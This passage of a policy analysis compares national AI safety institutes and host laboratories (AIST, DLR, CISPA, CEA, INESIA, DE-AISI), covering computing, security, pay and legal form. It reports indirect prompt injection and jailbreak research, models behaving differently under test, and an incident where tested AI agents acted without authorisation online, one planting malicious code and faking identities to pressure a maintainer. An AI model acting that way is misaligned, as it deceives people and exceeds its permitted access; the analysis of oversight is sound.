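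A standing laboratory makes it easier to replace supercomputers. For ABCI 3.0, AIST expanded the power supply and cooling at its existing data centre instead of building on a new site. The building now has 6 megawatts of electrical capacity. The first two versions together drew up to 2.3 megawatts, according to The Next Platform's *AIST taps HPE and Nvidia for next gen AI cloud machine* (2024). AIST's engineers had also run the earlier machines, and they kept the operating system and job scheduler similar so that users could switch easily.

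In June 2025 the new machine ranked 15th on the TOP500 list of supercomputers and fourth on a test of the mixed-precision arithmetic used in AI, according to the OECD.

### Who can use it

AIST owns ABCI, and its marketing subsidiary, AIST Solutions, sells the computing time to public bodies and companies. Customers must be organisations, and each must sign a contract and name someone responsible for its use (ABCI, 2024). Since April 2024 these terms have also covered AIST's own researchers. AIST revised the terms again in March 2026 (ABCI, 2026).

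ABCI's customers pay for computing time in points. In fiscal 2024, before ABCI 3.0 opened, a point cost 220 yen and the smallest purchase was 1,000 points, or about 1,375 euros, according to ABCI. A server with eight A100 chips had a billing coefficient of 6.0, which probably means six points an hour. At that rate, each chip would have cost about 165 yen, or roughly one euro, an hour, which a university team could afford when trying out an idea.

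Many people want cheap access to ABCI. Takano and colleagues, who work for AIST and its subsidiary, explain that the older ABCI could no longer meet demand for generative AI promptly. Because Japanese companies were by then offering similar computing, the team wanted ABCI 3.0 to concentrate on difficult research of national importance and on AI start-ups. They planned to relax the limits on how many servers one job could use and for how long.

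Demand still seems high. When the service for fiscal 2026 opened on 30 April, ABCI (2026) at first accepted only existing users and limited how many points they could request. On 30 October, five months before the end of the fiscal year, ABCI (2026) announced that it would stop issuing points for that year. It may have planned that date in advance, but the earlier limits suggest that it had little spare capacity.

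For a state AI institute, prompt access to a computer matters more than the machine's ranking. A ministry might need a new model tested within two weeks. If paying customers are using the whole machine, the institute needs either reserved servers or the right to interrupt other users' work. A state that owns the machine can set such a rule, but it still has to do so.

ABCI's *Agreements & Terms of Use* include export-control forms, with a checklist for people who are not residents of Japan. Residents with close ties to a foreign government or employer may also need a check under Japanese export law. These procedures protect technology that AIST is not allowed to share freely, but they make it slower to bring in specialists from abroad.

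### ABCI and the frontier developers

AIST now offers long server reservations for what it calls frontier AI. Projects in this programme must develop general-purpose models with advanced reasoning and use at least 32 servers, in principle between 1 July 2026 and 30 March 2027 (ABCI, 2026).

If the 256 chips in thirty-two servers ran at 40% of their peak speed for the whole nine months, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵, about four times as many. With all 766 servers, ABCI could reach the EU figure in about seven weeks. The largest models have needed far more, and one that took 50 times the EU figure would occupy the whole machine for over six years.

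In 2024 the American company xAI started a cluster called Colossus with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 16 times as many chips as AIST has. The H100 is about as fast as the H200s in ABCI. The leading developers have expanded a great deal since 2024, but they rarely publish how much computing they use, so an exact comparison with what they have today isn't possible. They can also use their chips for one project, while AIST has to share ABCI among many.

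AIST therefore can't train a model that competes with the best, and several more upgrades like the last probably wouldn't change this. It can train smaller models, study how models learn and adapt open models to Japanese, as in the Swallow project.

Testing AI models is a much more realistic use of ABCI than training them, because running a finished model takes far less computing. A few of ABCI's servers can hold a very large open model. Researchers could run thousands of trials on it, or retrain it slightly to see whether its safeguards disappear. But the leading companies don't release their best models openly, so researchers would need the developer's permission to test those, even with ABCI's 6,128 chips.

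ABCI's computing servers connect to the internet only through separate gateway machines. A testing body would want to keep this arrangement because it makes it easier to control what an experimental AI agent can reach, although the gateways still need the right settings.

### An email from 2018

On 13 April 2018, a senior AIST chemist emailed a company a file describing how to make a fluorine compound, a method AIST treated as a trade secret. Police arrested him on 15 June 2023. Chemistry World reported that the data had gone to a Chinese chemical manufacturer.

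The chemist had worked at AIST since April 2002. In 2006 he also became a professor at a university in Beijing, according to a newspaper investigation cited in DW's *Japan* (2023). On 5 July 2023 prosecutors indicted him and AIST dismissed him, as Lokmat Times' *Japan* (2023) reported.

On 25 February 2025 the Tokyo District Court convicted him of disclosing a trade secret for wrongful gain. It fined him 2 million yen (about 12,500 euros) and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, suspended for four years. He would normally avoid prison if he committed no further crime in that time.

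The case had nothing to do with AI, but the weakness it exposed would be serious for an AI testing body. A method for getting round a frontier model's safeguards can easily be sent by email, unlike the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which can fill a thousand gigabytes or more. The threat of prosecution may deter some people, but prosecuting someone five years after a leak doesn't recover the secret.

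AIST tightened information security, set up its research security division, improved how it manages technical data and gave staff more training in research ethics. These measures address the general problem, but AIST has not shown how quickly it would now notice a single suspicious email.

DW discussed the broader conclusion that some people drew about foreign scientists at the time. Restricting foreign staff would have been especially harmful to AIRC, which had recruited many of them, and it would not stop a Japanese employee from selling a secret. Close checks on second jobs and on access to files would better address what happened in this case. The chemist had apparently held his post in Beijing for 12 years when he sent the email.

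Large institutes find it particularly difficult to keep one unit more secure than the rest. AIST encourages its staff to share ideas, work with companies and take joint appointments, and its culture and computer systems reflect this. An AI unit with access to unreleased models would need stricter security habits than neighbouring laboratories. CEA has long experience of separating restricted work from open work, while AIST is still developing its procedures.

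### DLR and dependable machines

The Institute for AI Safety and Security is part of DLR, Germany's Helmholtz centre for research on aviation, space, energy and transport. The institute's name is almost exactly what a government might call a body that tests frontier AI. It has sites in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, and in Ulm.

DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* defines a safe system as one that works reliably and without faults, and a secure one as protected against outside attacks. The institute wants to deal with both together. This makes sense for a driverless car, which may recognise every pedestrian in good conditions but is still dangerous if someone can fool its camera with a sticker.

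Four scientific departments do the research:

- AI engineering, including how people and AI work together;
- algorithms, with attention to their effects on society;
- data infrastructure for safety-critical uses;
- the computer systems on which AI runs, and how to protect them from attack.

Another unit handles strategy and technology transfer. The institute focuses mainly on road, rail and water transport, but also mentions aerospace, energy and industrial production. Its data research would, for example, help railway and car companies share information without giving up control of it. Michael Felderer is the institute's acting director.

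The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has decades of experience developing, certifying and operating systems whose failure can kill people, and its researchers can use large data sets from its test facilities. A new AI institute would struggle to find engineers who know both how neural networks fail and what proof of reliability an aviation authority will accept.

The same experience explains why the institute's idea of safety differs from the one common in frontier AI. An engineer who checks a car's vision system knows what it is for, so she can list the objects it must recognise, choose weather and light conditions, and agree on an acceptable error rate. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, whose tasks may range from writing a poem to attacking a computer network. Its testers have to look for abilities the developer never planned, and for signs that the model behaves differently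 when it seems to be under test.

DLR's account of the institute doesn't mention general-purpose models or large language models, though individual researchers may well work on them. The federal government's AI strategy mentions DLR's expansion of research for economically important infrastructure, so the state seems to have wanted DLR to focus on such work.

Some of the institute's questions also apply to frontier models, such as when an authority can approve an AI system that continues to receive updates after it goes into service. Car regulators face this problem when a manufacturer changes a car's software overnight. Governments face it when a developer changes a frontier model after they have tested it.

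### CISPA starts from the attacker

CISPA, Helmholtz's information security centre, does work closer to frontier AI. Its researchers study how someone could break or misuse a computer system, and they now attack language models as well.

In 2023 a team that included CISPA researchers described *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and a language model may follow them when it reads the text. If an AI assistant can read and send a user's messages, hidden instructions could make it forward private information. The team demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The problem has become more important as companies let AI agents use the web and other programs.

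Another group at CISPA collected about 1,400 *jailbreaks*, prompts that people had shared online to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The best worked on the leading models of the time in about 95% of attempts. Developers have since changed their models, so the figure is out of date, but collecting real attacks and trying them systematically is close to what a national testing body does.

CISPA can move into such subjects more easily than DLR's institute because it is a separate centre devoted to information security and doesn't have to justify a study of chatbots to aerospace engineers. But it lacks DLR's long experience in certification. Its researchers also build their careers on published papers, so a government that asked CISPA to find weaknesses in a model would need a separate agreement about what stays secret and who gets the results first.

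DLR and CISPA both belong to the Helmholtz Association and should complement each other. For example, DLR's engineers could set out what evidence a regulator needs before approving an AI system in a power station, while CISPA's researchers try to break the system. Helmholtz's joint programmes exist partly to encourage such cooperation. But the two centres work mainly in different research fields, and cooperation across fields takes more than shared membership.

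### CEA's caution about generative AI

Inria leads French software research. Hcéres found good work in the field at CEA, notably at its List institute, but did not consider CEA a national leader. Computer science is also relatively weak by CEA's own standards, as CEA accounts for 1.9% of French papers in the subject, about a seventh of Inria's share, compared with 2.9% of French papers in all subjects.

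Inria publishes more than CEA of the kind of research that would matter to a government trying to understand the newest AI models. The comparison is a little unfair to CEA, because Inria is a computer science institute and CEA is also responsible for work on nuclear reactors and warheads.

The evaluators thought CEA's history was part of the explanation. CEA made its name with physical achievements, such as reactors and chips, and used computing to support them. Its managers still use the term "scientific computing" to mean this supporting role. In industries such as aircraft and medicine, however, engineers now do much of the design on a computer and build the physical object only at the end. The committee saw a risk that some people inside CEA would resist this change.

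CEA's digital researchers also work in separate groups with different partners and funding. A chip laboratory may depend on a few large manufacturers, while a software team applies for public grants. In 2021 CEA set up a "digital mission" to connect them. The committee welcomed it but didn't think it amounted to proper management of digital research across CEA. AIST has a similar problem, with AI, security and computing in different units.

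Links with Inria could make up for some of this, but they are weak. The one joint team, Mind, works at NeuroSpin, CEA's brain-imaging centre near Paris. National programmes on AI, cryptography and quantum technology also bring researchers from the two bodies together. AI software is clearly a subject where another body leads or shares the lead. Hcéres observed that CEA should take more care over such subjects, though it is remarkably good at positioning itself on those where it can lead.

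The committee found CEA cautious about generative AI. CEA has long used older AI methods, but it started with generative AI in late 2023 through a trial for support staff, and wanted to learn from that trial before planning wider use. It also chose new approaches to AI as one of the topics where it would speed up research. The committee accepted that CEA shouldn't follow every fashion, but worried that it could fall behind competitors who use generative AI to design new drugs or devices.

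The evaluators warned that researchers who have used supercomputers and predictive AI for years can underestimate what generative AI will change. Any permanent institution faces this risk, because experts in the previous method usually advise its managers. CEA also has trouble hiring AI specialists at the salaries it offers, so it can't count on new hires to correct those experts.

Security requirements also slow CEA down. The most modern software often runs on American cloud services and keeps gaining AI functions, but CEA can't readily use these services because it wants to keep control of its data. Hcéres told it to look constantly for French and European alternatives. The same precautions that would let CEA test a secret model safely make it harder for its staff to get everyday experience with the newest tools.

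In a September 2025 letter, CEA's administrator general, Anne-Isabelle Etienvre, welcomed the committee's recommendations, including the urgent study of generative AI, and promised them sustained attention over the next five years. CEA plans normally cover that period, but the models that prompted the warning will be long out of date before it ends.

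## National AI institutes in the three countries and the choice of legal form

France, Germany and Japan all had large public laboratories with AI researchers when they decided to set up national institutes to test AI. All three turned to agencies that already worked on cybersecurity, software or regulation, rather than building the institutes mainly inside CEA, a Helmholtz centre or AIST. So far, none of the three institutes can hire staff in its own name.

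### France's network of four bodies

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. LNE (2025) lists its four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the computer science institute;
- LNE itself, the national metrology and testing laboratory;
- PEReN, a government unit of experts on digital regulation.

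The prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Its missions are to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models, secure advanced models and support regulators.

Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, explains in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA is not a new body and has no legal personality. It therefore can't employ engineers, buy computers or sign confidentiality agreements with AI developers, so its members do these things under their own rules. Inria's permanent researchers are mostly civil servants, while LNE is an EPIC like CEA and hires under the labour code. People testing the same model for INESIA may therefore have different employers and pay scales.

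INESIA doesn't seem to have a budget of its own either, although France 2030, a state investment programme, supports it. In September 2026 Inria launched a 13.5 million euro research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This is plausibly the programme that Le Voyer had described as one of INESIA's tasks. The Sénat noted that the 2026 budget gave the defence and security secretariat 18 more posts, while other services in the same budget programme lost 25. But the secretariat also oversees ANSSI and has many other duties, so INESIA may have gained few or none of those posts.

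The arrangement let France start quickly with experienced people. LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, and Inria had worked with the other three members under agreements several years old. Turning the network into a working institute has taken longer. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes, the state's audit court, still listed INESIA among the initiatives the government needed to put into practice (*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

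In August 2026 ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess systems that use AI and was looking for a contractor to check its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). A second opinion on a new method is sensible, though it also means that ANSSI is buying some of its expertise despite belonging to a network of four expert bodies.

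INESIA covers much more than frontier AI. Le Voyer wants it to develop measures and test procedures that assess properties such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency in all the systems the EU's AI Act regulates. One early project was a public ranking of language models on French-language tests, some using questions from the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam. The ranking should help a French company choose a chatbot, but it reveals little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

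### Germany's start with two regulators

Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, approved an AI safety institute on 8 June 2026 (DPA, *Germany to set up AI safety institute*, 2026). Germany had endorsed an international statement in favour of such institutes in Seoul more than two years earlier. Interest in the subject grew in Germany when people began to worry that criminals might use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to attack the financial system.

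Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) opened in Berlin on 31 August without a ceremony or photo session, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now it is a "virtual" institution, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), a report from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). It draws on staff who handle security at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and safety at the Federal Network Agency.

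Both of DE-AISI's hosts are regulators. The BSI can enforce rules on information security, and the Federal Network Agency has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany. But DE-AISI has no regulatory powers, and the BSI has said publicly that the institute isn't meant to have any.

Saarland proposed putting the institute in Saarbrücken, which has the Helmholtz centre CISPA, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and two Max Planck institutes. The state's premier offered help that could include paying the rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of parliament preferred Dresden or Darmstadt. The government reportedly chose Berlin because it wanted the institute close to the ministries.

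That decision covers only the first phase. In the second, the government plans to give the institute more subjects and more capacity, but it hasn't chosen the site or the legal form. Saarland intends to try again to host it, so DE-AISI could still be located next to a Helmholtz centre.

### Japan's agency for new tasks

Japan placed the secretariat of its AI Safety Institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) in February 2024. Like AIST, IPA is an incorporated administrative agency under the industry ministry, METI. The institute went to IPA, which handles cybersecurity and digital skills, although METI also had AIST, a research agency with hundreds of AI specialists.

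IPA has gained many other tasks since then. In a May 2026 presentation, it listed work on national cybersecurity, shared data systems, and investments and loan guarantees for chips and AI. An IPA executive warned in the same presentation that an agency that only adds tasks and departments tends to split into separate units, with its people, money and information scattered among them. The agency has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, which it says is meant to make its role clearer.

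In October 2026 the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced that a team of ethical hackers would start work inside IPA the following month, according to Japan Today's *Japan to launch team of white-hat hackers to counter waves of cyberattacks*. It followed a run of data leaks and the discovery of serious flaws in the programming language PHP. The hackers could be useful colleagues for the AI institute, since frontier models are now good at finding such flaws.

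AIST's known contribution to Japan's national AI institute is work on methods, such as the quality guideline that appears in the institute's data guidebook. AIST doesn't host the institute, and there is little sign that it runs the institute's tests of advanced models.

Japan may soon need more from the institute, because a draft revision of the government's AI plan calls for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse. The government published the draft in June 2026, only six months after the original plan, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

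### Why the big laboratories were not the hosts

None of the three governments seems to have explained why it passed over its big laboratory, but their reasons for choosing other hosts give some clues.

In France, the state put Inria in charge of the research part of its AI strategy in 2018, and in 2024 it divided national research programmes so that Inria got software and CEA got components. Inria was therefore the obvious choice for testing AI models. But CEA also has relevant experts. It leads a national AI research programme with Inria and CNRS, and in August 2026 the head of CEA-List's AI programme, Cédric Gouy-Pailler, explained an incident with OpenAI's models to the public in CEA's *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* INESIA would have to ask CEA for such experts, because CEA isn't a member.

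The BSI already handled AI safety for the German government, so the new institute could start with BSI staff within three months. A Helmholtz centre would have had to take people out of programmes that run until the end of 2027. Among the Helmholtz centres, DLR's institute for AI safety concentrates on transport, and CISPA is far from the ministries in Berlin.

Cybersecurity agencies have another advantage as hosts: they are used to handling secrets and issuing urgent warnings. They are less suited to long research projects, and they don't have a computer like AIST's ABCI. The choice of hosts therefore suggests that governments wanted a fast start and quick advice. It is only weak evidence that a big laboratory would be the wrong place to build expertise over 20 years.

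### The argument for a federally owned company

Pralle and colleagues think that a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government would be a promising permanent form for DE-AISI. Their argument has five steps:

1. The institute needs leading experts, and ordinary public pay may not be enough to attract them.
2. Parliament can exempt a federal company from the ban on better pay.
3. Parliament can also let the company carry money from one year to the next, which helps because AI risks don't follow the budget calendar.
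4. Developers will share confidential information more readily with a body that is clearly separate from regulators.
5. A company can combine these advantages while the government, as its only shareholder, keeps control.

The model is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, a federally owned GmbH that funds high-risk projects. Parliament passed a special law for it in 2023, and Section 5 lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more than the federal scale if it has compelling reasons. Lawmakers reasoned that an employer in a very competitive field has to negotiate quickly and make binding offers. SPRIND can make such an offer before a candidate's other offer expires, while an institute under the full ban first has to ask a ministry for an exemption.

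Under Section 3(2), SPRIND can manage 30% of its yearly federal allocation itself and carry it into the next year. An AI institute with 75 million euros a year could carry over up to 22.5 million on the same terms.

SPRIND's pay rule is probably much more useful than the one for Helmholtz centres, which can pay salaries above the scale only with non-public money. SPRIND depends on federal funding, so an exemption that excluded public money would do little for it. Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, wants a pay rule like SPRIND's for DE-AISI.

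### How much higher pay would cost

Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report from the payroll company Rise, which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen 45% since 2023. This shows strong demand, but not how far their salaries exceed the German federal scale. It also doesn't show how many specialists would accept lower pay to work in public service or to study unreleased models.

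CEA's experience is better evidence that low pay hurts hiring, since outside evaluators blamed uncompetitive salaries for its trouble recruiting AI and cybersecurity staff. The premise therefore seems right for at least some of the staff DE-AISI needs, though probably not all of them. A lawyer or government procurement expert, for example, may find the ordinary federal salary acceptable.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to paying specialists above the federal scale. Most German proposals would give the institute between 60 and 75 million euros a year, or somewhat more. Paying 100 specialists 80,000 euros each above that scale would add 8 million euros a year, or 11% to 13% of such a budget. The institute could afford this if the law allowed it.

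### What the company form adds

Setting up an institute as a limited company (GmbH) does not automatically exempt it from Germany's ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees, as the Helmholtz centres with that legal form show. SPRIND is an even clearer example, because the government founded it as a GmbH in 2019 but it still needed a special law, which came only in 2023, to be exempted.

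An institute doesn't need to be a company to carry unspent money into the next year, either. The Federal Budget Code allows this for any funds that Parliament designates for the purpose, and research bodies of various legal forms already do it under the 2012 Academic Freedom Act. But carrying money over solves only part of the problem that Pralle and colleagues describe. If a new model changes the institute's priorities in March, its managers need to move money between projects that month, and a reserve from the previous year helps only if they can spend it on the new work.

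Pralle and colleagues accept that these benefits depend on the law that sets up the institute, the exemptions in that law and the company's articles of association, rather than on the company form itself. They leave open whether a public-law body could get the same treatment. The Academic Freedom Act suggests that it could, at least for the budget, and Parliament could presumably also write SPRIND's pay rule into a law on a public-law institute.

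The GmbH still has some smaller advantages. The government can found one without a new law, whereas a new federal public-law institution needs an act of Parliament. The government can also adapt the company's articles to the institute's needs, and managers can reorganise the company fairly easily. But a GmbH would need an act to get SPRIND's freedoms, so it would save little time unless the government was willing to start without them.

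Limited liability also gives the state less protection than it seems to. Wählisch recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) that AI agents being tested by the British AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet in July 2026. One agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and wasn't actively monitoring it. If a German test went wrong like this and damaged a hospital's computers, limited liability could cap what the state legally owed, but ministers could hardly refuse to pay because the company had run out of money.

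### Distance from regulators and access to models

An institute needs a developer's permission to test a model before release or to see information that isn't public. Pralle and colleagues worry that DE-AISI's present hosts will make developers cautious. If a developer told the institute that an unreleased model sometimes ignores its safeguards, and the Federal Network Agency found out, the agency could ask the European Commission to use its powers under the AI Act against the company. A developer worried about this might tell the institute less.

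The paper suggests that DE-AISI should share only general findings with the two regulators and withhold confidential details about individual developers. It also urges the government to settle the institute's remit soon, because developers will hesitate to work with a scientific partner that might later become an enforcer. The remit is still disputed. Bitkom wants the institute to concentrate on major threats from frontier models, whereas DFKI researchers want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI at work too.

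This concern is plausible, but there is little evidence that separating an institute from regulation gives it more access. The British institute has no regulatory powers, yet Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that recent reporting on it shows how hard it can be to get pre-release access. Developers may have other reasons to refuse, such as fear of leaks or reluctance to delay a release. France has taken the opposite approach by making support for regulators one of INESIA's missions. Comparing what the two institutes get to see would be a good test, but neither developers nor governments publish enough about their agreements to allow it.

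A company would also be less independent of the government than its separate legal status suggests. Pralle and colleagues point out that the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the managing director, could give instructions and would have a broad right to information. These powers are meant to keep the company accountable, but they would also let a ministry demand confidential details that a developer had shared, unless the law limited what the government could ask for and how it could use the answer. A developer would probably care more about that limit than about the company's separate legal status.

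### Britain's unit in a ministry

The British AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology ministry and has no separate legal personality. According to Pralle and colleagues, it has 66 million pounds a year (about 76 million euros), priority access to computing, and a more competitive pay structure than the rest of the civil service.

| | France | Germany | Japan | United Kingdom |
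|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2025 | August 2026 | February 2024 | November 2023 |
| Home | Four existing bodies | BSI and Federal Network Agency | IPA | Science and technology ministry |
| Own legal personality | No | Not so far | No | No |
| Funding | €13.5 million for a related research programme | Proposals of about €60–75 million a year | No separate figure | £66 million a year |

Britain's example weakens the claim that an institute has to leave the administration to pay well. Germany might not be able to simply copy the arrangement, because a German ministry would still need an exception from its own pay rules, but a company would need one too. The French figure in the table isn't comparable with the British one because it leaves out the salaries that INESIA's members already pay.

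A unit inside a ministry is well placed to give urgent advice because its staff can see classified material and talk to the responsible officials the same day. Much of DE-AISI's planned work is of this kind, including regular risk assessments for the whole government and quick analysis of new dangers. A company with security clearances and a nearby office could also do this work, but the government would have to set up the channels that a ministry already has.

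The main danger for a unit inside a ministry is that the minister can change its purpose. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on national security and American competitiveness. To protect against such sudden changes, Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

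A GmbH would give only limited protection, because its sole shareholder can replace the managing director and rewrite the articles. A public-law body whose tasks and right to publish are set out in a law would be safer, because a minister who wanted to silence it would need a majority in Parliament or would have to work indirectly through its budget. However, Parliament would also have to amend the law whenever the institute needed a new task, unless the law described its field broadly.

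### From a dangerous finding to action

Wählisch's main concern is that the British institute can discover that a model is dangerous but can't necessarily make the company delay its release or improve its safeguards. The institute also has a reason to avoid harsh criticism, since it could lose access to the next model. Companies can mention in their reports that a government institute tested a model but leave out what the testers found.

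None of the proposed legal forms solves this problem, and a rule that lets DE-AISI share only general findings with regulators could make it worse, even though it might win developers' trust. Suppose DE-AISI finds that an unreleased model gives working instructions for making a dangerous virus. Under this rule, it could warn regulators that some new models have this ability, but it couldn't name the model. The developer may fix the model voluntarily or release it unchanged the following week.

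The law could instead protect confidential details in normal cases and require the institute to report a specific, serious danger to a named authority. Developers would know the exception before they agreed to a test. Some might still refuse, but the institute wouldn't have to decide during a crisis whether to break its promise of confidentiality. The law would also have to specify who judges whether a danger is serious. If the institute's director decides alone, the fear of losing access could influence the decision, so a small independent panel with security clearance might be better.

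An institute that handles such secrets also needs outside scrutiny. Wählisch wants an independent review of serious incidents during tests, as well as strict limits on what AI agents can access. When results have to stay secret, the institute could publish anonymised cases and totals, such as the number of evaluations that led a developer to change a model. Parliament could ask for these figures whatever the institute's legal form, but if the institute were a company, Parliament would normally have to go through the ministry that holds the shares.
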